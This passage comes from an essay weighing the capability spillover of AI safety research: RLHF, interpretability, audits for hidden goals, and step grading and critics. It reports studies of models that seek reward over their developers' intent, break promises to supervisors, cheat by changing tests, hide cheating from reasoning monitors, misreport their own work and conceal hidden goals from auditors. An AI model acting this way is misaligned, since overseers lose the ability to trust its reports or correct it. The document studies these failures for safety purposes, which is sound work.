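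Habryka thought that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that others would soon have used RLHF this way, because the only capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind had announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT, but Irving had already moved there from OpenAI, so Sparrow isn't independent evidence either.

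Habryka also objected that people had defended RLHF research in two incompatible ways. They called it valuable because it probably wouldn't happen without them, and harmless because it would happen anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it eventually. That answer is consistent, but it means that both the benefit and the harm of the research come from getting the method earlier.

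There is some evidence on whether supervised training was nearly as good. In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the model trained with the full method to the largest model trained only on demonstrations about 73 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. OpenAI later sold text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and then text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning. Several people who had used both noticed only a modest improvement, and one who used them almost daily found the earlier step, from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, much larger. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-002 also relied on human ratings, so human feedback still mattered even if Christiano was right about the third step of RLHF.

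### One to four weeks, or eight to sixteen

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano found plausible. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
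|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Free chat interface and unnoticed earlier progress | RLHF, for at least half of the effect |
| Without the release | People would have caught on soon, probably with GPT-4 | Some chance of a much less intense race |
| Effect of the extra money | About the same as other AI investment | Three to five times as much, because more of it aims at AGI |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

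Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much the extra investment matters. Christiano estimated that a lasting rise of 2 to 5 per cent in investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, and that a rise for a single year would bring it less than a week closer. Multiplying one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by adding a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and by assuming that the extra investment would last.

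These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. If that part is at least half, as Habryka thought, RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks. If it is a tenth, which is closer to Christiano's view, RLHF accounts for less than three days. A tenth seems low to me as RLHF's share of ChatGPT's appeal, given the 73 per cent preference for the full method, but that appeal adds little time if a competitor would soon have matched it.

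In the earlier example of 25 years of serial work, each lost week adds about 0.06 of a percentage point of risk, so losing eight weeks adds about half a point. RLHF would still have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk from later systems by more than that, which is possible if it really was a precondition for better methods.

Habryka was at least as worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race. He considered them less careful than the labs that had been leading, and feared that regulation would become harder once both were committed. Another participant replied that large companies might welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. A change in who is competing can matter more than lost weeks. In the earlier risk formula, a fall of one percentage point in the careful developer's chance of leading adds 0.3 percentage points to total risk, as much as losing five weeks does.

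### What Bing's "Sydney" shows

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile to users. A commentator in Communications of the ACM found this puzzling, because ChatGPT rarely behaved that way and the two systems seemed closely related.

The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft had licensed a newer model from OpenAI before OpenAI had applied RLHF, and had then hurried to release it before Google's chatbot. The software developer Simon Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, suspected something similar but called this account speculation. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4, and its public description of the training mentioned fine-tuning but not RLHF. According to a press report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. This evidence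 is consistent with Branwen's account but doesn't prove it.

Habryka argued that if Microsoft had trained its chatbot Sydney with supervised training, the next best method after RLHF, the result suggested that this method could not produce a commercially viable chatbot. Others replied that Microsoft had probably done its supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older supervised models did not. Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could also search the web during conversations and find articles about its own behaviour. Given these differences, one bad product is weak evidence of how well a competent team could have done without RLHF.

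One participant thought that the two kinds of training might produce similar numbers of good answers but differ more in how many bad ones they prevent. Companies deciding whether to release a product may care more about the bad answers, since a few alarming conversations can embarrass them. Tests of average quality would then understate RLHF's commercial value. But if Branwen's guess was right, Microsoft was in enough of a hurry to release a model without RLHF, so the method affected how the product behaved more than whether it reached the public.

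### Feedback from people, models and tests

Developers have since made feedback training cheaper and easier to copy. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods that avoid training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using the same formula as a reward model for the chance that a person prefers one to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs.

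AI systems have also taken over much of the judging. In 2022 Anthropic showed that a model guided by written principles could compare answers for harmlessness. For programming and mathematics, developers often use automatic graders, such as tests that check whether a program works. A company that can replace contractors with a model or a test can afford far more feedback.

In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, Meta released Llama 2, a set of open-weight models that included chatbots trained with RLHF. Anyone can download such a model, benefit from the feedback training without paying for it, and cheaply remove the refusals while keeping the assistant helpful. By 2026, every frontier lab was increasing its use of reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Careful and reckless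 developers now both depend on this kind of training, so the method itself no longer gives either an advantage.

### Models that work for the grader

A model trained on feedback can learn to do what its developer intends or whatever the grader rewards. Models that have learned either one behave the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, but they behave differently when the grader makes a mistake or is absent.

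Reward models make systematic mistakes. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of RLHF reward models while concealing that it did so, and had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test methods for finding hidden objectives. Because researchers gave these models the objective on purpose, the models show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

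In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They could not simply tell a model what the grader rewarded, because it might disbelieve them or recognise a test, so they changed its beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.

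The experiment needs two copies of the same model. One copy reads documents saying that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other reads documents saying the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Documents about the grader alone would not show this, because the model might infer that users share the grader's preference.

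The team applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a capability training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

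A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Belief about the grader | Early version breaks its promise | Late version breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards finishing the task (leadership wants honesty) | 40% | 87% |
| Rewards honesty (leadership wants the task finished) | 24% | 9% |

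The late version broke its promise about as often in the first condition as it had before reading any documents. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty in a graded setting therefore gives little reason to expect honesty where nobody is grading. In a similar test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

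Training that rewards cheating makes the problem worse. Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models on programming tasks, where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

The trend during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the o3 versions were not the product that OpenAI released. The invented documents described automatic code graders, so the study does not measure how people's ratings affect a chatbot. But the reasoning applies to any grader, including a reward model trained on human comparisons, and other models show signs of the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's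 GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking its grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

A company has good commercial reasons to stop a model from cheating in ways that customers notice. It has much less reason to remove reward-seeking itself, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as one that does what its developer intends. More training may not help, since it could teach the model what the grader rewards in more situations. A careful developer would spend money on this kind of remaining problem, and a reckless one would not.

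Both sides of the 2023 dispute can cite these results as support. Christiano had argued that researchers would learn more about the flaws of feedback training from real systems than from theory, and this study is an example. But the systems that make the flaws easy to study are far more capable than those of 2017, and developers use the same kind of training to improve them further.

### Why the spillover was so large

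RLHF corrected the fault that most limited what companies could sell. GPT-3 already had many of the abilities that customers wanted, but customers had to prompt it carefully to get them. A small amount of RLHF training made those abilities available to anyone who could type a request. A safety method will usually have large spillover when the unsafe behaviour it corrects is also the reason people don't use the product.

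A reward model learns whatever distinction people make between answers, so a developer can use the same method to make a model more harmless, more helpful or better at programming. OpenAI's first version put helpfulness first because the company told its contractors to do so. By contrast, a detector of hidden goals has only one use, and a developer can't use it to make a model better at programming.

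The method then spread to careful and reckless developers alike because it was cheap and easy to copy. It needed a few dozen contractors and little computing power compared with the original training, and OpenAI published the procedure in detail. If the method had doubled the cost of a model or required rare expertise, reckless developers would have adopted it more slowly, but careful ones might not have adopted it at all.

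The same features made RLHF easy to replace. Companies had a strong motive to fix a fault that annoyed every customer, and several supervised methods could fix part of it. So although the total spillover was very large, it would probably have come only weeks later without safety researchers. A funder who looks only at the total will overestimate the harm.

The RLHF case is a reason for new proposals to focus on failures that don't stop a product from selling. Christiano himself denies that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He asks for research on rare but very harmful failures, on answers that people cannot easily judge, and on cases where a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users.

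## Tools for reading a model's internals and its reasoning

A model's answers alone can't show whether it is doing what its developer intends or merely seeking reward, so researchers use interpretability to look for the difference inside the model. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. Either method can expose a dangerous model that has passed its tests, but this helps only a developer who would act on the discovery. Developers can also use interpretability to repair, train and redesign their models, which appeals to careful and reckless developers alike.

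### How the tools work

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer of the network. Activations carry information about the text and what the model will do next, but a person can't read them directly.

A probe is a small classifier that estimates one property from the activations. To build a probe for false statements, researchers record a model's activations on statements they have labelled true or false, then fit a weight to each number. The simplest kind estimates the probability that a statement is false as

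1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Probes are very cheap to run. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To check that, researchers can change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too, which is called steering.

A probe finds only what its builder thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

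h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, and nearly all the amounts a are zero. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. The dictionary may also lack the concept that matters.

Circuit tracing shows how features lead to an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature affects later ones, showed that the model had already computed a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this influenced the answer more than the tool's result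 did.

The paper's own method, the natural language autoencoder, produces descriptions in words. One copy of the model describes a list of activations, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured as

1 − (average squared error)/(average squared distance from the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true, and they often contain invented details. For example, a description may name a king when the text is about a dynasty but doesn't mention him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they check by other means. They put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur over several tokens.

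### Auditing for hidden goals

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't reveal when asked. To test how well an audit works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, all built from an open-weight Llama model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to disclose its behaviour.

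An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each examination it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
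| Opening words for the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't involve the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five interpretability tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On harder models, they often made no difference or made results worse.

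This experiment may underrate interpretability. Several of the tools gave the investigator activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. The investigator also ignored or misread some useful evidence, which a skilled human team might not have done. But the results show that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically improve an audit.

Reading what a model does may be enough to catch it if it makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two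 hours to examine the results, and identified all five correctly. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because strong evidence from single transcripts was lost among the many others.

These saboteurs had no training in concealment. A model that recognised the audit as a test could behave well until it was over, and interpretability is more useful in that case. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

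Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than on real conversations, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic. It flagged only 2 of 50 coding conversations from inside Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, though any single description may still be wrong.

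The method also produced evidence of reward-seeking. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its written output never mentioned. In another test, the team gave an AI investigator the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. With the descriptions, the investigator found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

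Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute found that probes and sparse autoencoders were useful for identifying models set up to underperform on purpose, but that these tools were also fragile and prone to missing such models.

If a model passes a test but seems to have recognised that it was being tested, a careful developer will spend time writing and running a more realistic test, while a reckless one will accept the pass. Like Project A in the earlier risk calculation, auditing tools therefore do almost nothing to reduce the risk from reckless developers unless an outside assessor or regulator can delay a release.

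### Debugging

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of their activations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data.

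Any developer would want that repair, even one that cared little about safety. Some commercial demand for such work already exists. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, lists research on finding faults in training data before training starts, and a system built with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information.

Debugging probably speeds up AI development a little, but less than its usefulness suggests. Customers notice when a chatbot replies in the wrong language, so its developer would have looked for the cause anyway. Demand for debugging also helps pay for tools that careful developers can use in audits. A funder therefore has little reason to pay for debugging, and little reason to avoid an audit tool just because someone could also debug with it.

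### Designing new architectures: the H3 case

The main example of interpretability advancing capabilities is H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every token with all the earlier ones. A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a running summary x of the text and updates it with each new token u:

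xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

Here y is the output, and the model learns the matrices A, B, C and D. The compute needed to process a text of length n grows in proportion to n·log n, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens takes about 13 times as much compute instead of 100. But these models were worse than transformers at language.

Earlier in 2022, Anthropic researchers had published a study of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

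In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this finding to work out what state space models lacked. They set two small tests, induction, in which a model must recall the token that followed a special marker, and associative recall, in which it must remember pairs, so that after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

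| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

The older designs could not reliably remember what followed a particular token, or compare tokens far apart. H3 does both with two state space layers. The first shifts its contents by one place at every step, so it always holds the last few tokens. The second can hold a token for the rest of the text. H3 gates their outputs by multiplying them by signals from the input. In the example, the gate lets the 2 into memory because the token before it was "a", and lets it out when "a" appears again.

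Research on how transformers work had thus helped produce a competing architecture. H3 models that kept two attention layers predicted text better than transformers of the same size, at sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters. These hybrids also generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

Defenders of interpretability replied that neither H3 nor earlier advances attributed to interpretability had contributed to any leading model. They pointed out that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow.

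That reply is weaker now, because some large models use designs related to H3. Hyena, a 2023 design, built on H3 and drew on the induction-heads study. Tri Dao of the H3 team co-wrote Mamba, published that December, which adapts H3's basic block and lets the model's memory depend on the current input. In 2024 AI21 Labs released Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with attention. Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-Next uses a form of linear attention, a related family of methods, in three quarters of its layers.

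Interpretability contributed much less to this than the models' lineage suggests, because all of the large models just mentioned keep some attention. In the last column of the table, H3 beats Gated State Spaces by 3 points without attention layers, but by only 0.2 when each has two. So designers who keep a little attention get nearly all of the benefit without the layer that interpretability inspired. This comparison covers only small models and one set of texts, but it comes from the H3 paper itself.

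H3 had other sources too. Its structure borrows from linear attention, and researchers had tested neural networks on associative recall since at least 2014. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with closing most of the gap in language modelling. The team also used knowledge of hardware to write FlashConv, fast code for graphics chips that the survey calls a direct ancestor of the code behind later designs.

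Interpretability supplied a good diagnosis. It still somewhat influences how researchers test new designs, since *Zoology* (2023), a later study of recall in efficient language models, cites both H3 and the induction-heads paper. But other researchers could probably have reached the same diagnosis from the older recall tests, perhaps somewhat later.

### Whether success would change the record

Some researchers call interpretability reliably beneficial because they can't name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability research. Soares also supports the research, but he doesn't expect that to remain true. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But if researchers ever understand AI well enough to affect how it turns out, he expects them to find serious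 capability improvements before they make AI safe. He thinks they will have to stop publishing some of their work before then.

Soares's prediction is compatible with the good record, because a field that has explained little has given capability researchers little to use. For the same reason, the record is little evidence of the field's safety benefits.

Another argument for his view is that capabilities work is easier than alignment work and has far more people, so a general insight will probably be used there first. The reply is that a new idea adds little to a field that already has many working ones, but could be decisive in a field that has none. The cost of experiments also matters, because developers have made most advances by trying changes and keeping those that helped. As models become more expensive to train, that approach gets harder, which gives developers more reason to look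 for ideas in interpretability.

One reader of Soares's post would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone had tools for looking inside their models and habitually used them. In the earlier example of 25 years of serial work, losing six months adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk. Tools that reliably exposed hidden goals could easily reduce risk by more than that, but only if the leading developers acted on what they found.

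### Guiding training with interpretability

A developer can also use interpretability to influence what a model learns, a practice that became disputed in early 2026. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate, which gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. With a feature dictionary, a developer can see both changes in the update to the model, and Goodfire wants to let developers keep one and discard the other. Deleting the pirate feature from the update doesn't work, because the model learns to represent the same thing another way during training.

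Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied a related idea at Goodfire to hallucinations, the false claims that models make in factual answers. They trained Google's Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. One probe picks out the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model looks at the claim again and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
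3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, and 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. The other 35 points came from inserting those retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The untrained model, given the same alarms and inserted corrections, still produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations, so more than half of the benefit was available without training on the probes.

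Scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, whereas using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't just become more cautious. Its scores on standard capability tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU. The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results.

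This method has almost no capability spillover by the benchmark test. But false claims put customers off, and RLHF showed how much a company can earn by fixing such a fault, so reckless developers would have good reason to adopt the method.

Critics object that training a model against a deception detector teaches it to evade the detector. The model can avoid being flagged either by not deceiving or by representing deception in a form the detector misses, and training rewards both equally.

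Prasad and colleagues respond by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's responses. The trained model can change the frozen copy's activations only by writing something different. After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's, so the trained model hadn't learned to evade the probes by changing how it represents things internally. They conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but acknowledge that longer training might change this.

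The result may not carry over to hidden goals. False claims appear in the text, so a model that changes its text to pass the probe has usually changed the behaviour that mattered. But the text is only evidence of a hidden goal, so the model can remove that evidence and keep the goal.

### Keeping a detector for the final test

The critics' more serious worry is that developers could run out of ways to test a model. A developer that trains a model on its answers can still check its written reasoning, and one that also trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. If it trains on the internals too and the monitoring tools stop flagging problems, it may have no way to tell whether the problems are gone or the model has learned to hide them.

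An invented example shows who would lose most from this. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous hidden goal, and a detector catches 18 of them with no false alarms. Training against the detector removes the goal from 10 of the 20. The other 10 may or may not learn to evade the detector. A careful developer holds back every model the detector flags, and a reckless one releases them anyway.

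| | Dangerous share of reckless developer's releases | Dangerous share of careful developer's releases |
|---|---|---|
| No training against the detector | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 82 (2.4%) |
| Training, and the detector then catches only 1 of 10 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 99 (9.1%) |
| Training, and the detector still catches 9 of 10 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1 of 91 (1.1%) |

If models learn to evade the detector, the training halves the danger from the reckless developer and nearly quadruples the danger from the careful one. These effects almost exactly cancel if the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of leading, as in the earlier risk calculation. If the detector keeps working, both developers become safer. The training's overall benefit therefore depends heavily on how often it leads to evasion, which nobody has measured for hidden goals in the most advanced models.

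Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wants more experiments on using model internals in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that some things may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it was being watched. He thinks a new probe could probably still read a model that was trained against a fixed one. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, since the model might end up with internals that no probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the final test.

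A critic replied that companies tend to use whatever works unless somebody has shown that it causes evasion, and that they should instead have to show first that it doesn't. Nanda had also expected the method to be very awkward to add to leading companies' training systems. Another participant thought adding it would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that scoring responses with a probe would be easier than the other methods.

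Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and feature dictionaries. A developer tests a model far less often than it runs these tools in training, so testing can use slower methods, such as AI investigators or models that describe activations in words. Goodfire acknowledges that nobody has tested this properly, and that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. Training that makes one tool unreliable might therefore make several unreliable.

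### Reading a model's written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, and a developer can use an ordinary language model to monitor it. The same problem arises if training penalises what the monitor finds. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Counting only the cheating that appeared in the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

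Here, as with a hidden goal, the text is only evidence of the behaviour, so a model can easily avoid the penalty by leaving something out. The OpenAI researchers therefore advised against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

Even in a test with no such penalty, a model may not reveal its reasons for acting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but gave it background instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

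Interpretability can fill some of the gap. Here, as in the blackmail test and the macro task, descriptions of the model's activations revealed something missing from its written output. But those descriptions contain too many invented details to replace visible reasoning, so losing it would make audits less reliable even with current interpretability tools.

All developers now have some reason to keep reasoning readable, because it helps them find mistakes. That could change if a model that reasons without words became faster or cheaper to run. A reckless developer would switch at once, while a careful one might accept a slower model to keep the record. Research that reduces the speed or money lost by keeping reasoning readable therefore lowers a safety tax that, for now, mostly careful developers would accept.

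### Which work to fund

Audits for hidden goals and methods that keep a model's reasoning readable favour careful developers most clearly. They add little to what a model can do, and they are useful when a developer is willing to delay a release or give up some performance. Fault-finding tools help all developers, but companies will pay for those themselves. General studies of how models compute are harder to judge. H3 suggests that their spillover into capabilities has been small so far, but Soares's warning applies to them more than to a tool built to find one kind of deception.

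Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep investing heavily in interpretability but to neglect models made to misbehave for study. Outside money probably adds more in that neglected area, for example by paying for test models that hide their behaviour better than those in AuditBench. Experiments on whether models learn to evade detectors are also worth funding. Researchers could train a model against one detector, then look for the same behaviour with several detectors not used in the training. The results would help careful developers decide whether to use such training, and would make it harder for other companies to claim that a model is safe because a detector found nothing.

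An applicant who proposes a new auditing tool should report how often investigators succeed without it on models made to misbehave in several ways. In AuditBench, the investigator succeeded more than a third of the time using only ordinary chat, and one of the interpretability tools made it perform worse.

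## Checking work that people cannot easily judge, and AI that does safety research

Even an honest model can give its developer a safety plan with a flaw that nobody can find. Scalable oversight helps people judge work that is too long or too hard to judge alone. Developers need it more as they hand AI systems larger tasks, including research on making the next systems safe. They also have a commercial reason to want it, because they can train a model on anything they can grade.

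### Grading each step

The cheapest way to grade a maths solution is to compare its final answer with the known one, but this also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI graded every step instead. Contractors marked about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral, and a grading model learned to predict their marks. It scored a new solution by multiplying together its estimates of the chance that each step was right:

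p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps that each have a 95 per cent chance of being correct give a score of 0.60. If the chance for one of them falls to 20 per cent, the score falls to 0.13, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each grader picked the solution it rated highest. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a grader trained on final answers. Choosing the most common answer was correct for 69.6 per cent. Lightman and colleagues thought step grading was also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. They called this combination of better results and greater safety a negative alignment tax, and hoped it would lead other developers to adopt the method.

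### Critics and prover-verifier games

People can't grade steps they don't understand, but they may be able to check a flaw once someone points it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The model then learned, through RLHF, to write critiques that contractors rated highly. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

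Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The game repeats these steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
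3. The verifier trains again, with the new sneaky solutions included.

As the game went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people in a hurry judged the helpful solutions more accurately. But the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded right answers alone. A careful developer might accept the smaller gain to get solutions its staff can check, but a reckless one would reward only right answers to get the extra accuracy.

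### What became of these methods

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its reasoning model R1 on reasoning tasks mostly with simple rule-based rewards, such as whether the final answer was right or the program passed its tests. It listed grading individual reasoning steps among its failed attempts, because steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the grader. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny also doubt that grading only the process can compete in many situations.

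Step grading therefore seems to have lost its commercial advantage within two years, at least for DeepSeek. A low or negative safety tax leads reckless developers to adopt a method, but they will drop it when a cheaper one works better.

Critics lasted longer because many tasks have no final answer to compare. Writing a mathematical proof is one such task, unless somebody translates the proof into a language that a computer can check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in written proofs and another to check that the faults were real. It then used the fault-finder to train a model that writes proofs. With a lot of computing power, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. DeepSeek may not have taken the idea from safety research, but its result shows that developers can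 use a critic to build the ability that the critic checks.

In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for grading answers in subjective fields. Some commentators traced it to the prover-verifier games, but that connection is unproven.

### Why better graders improve everything

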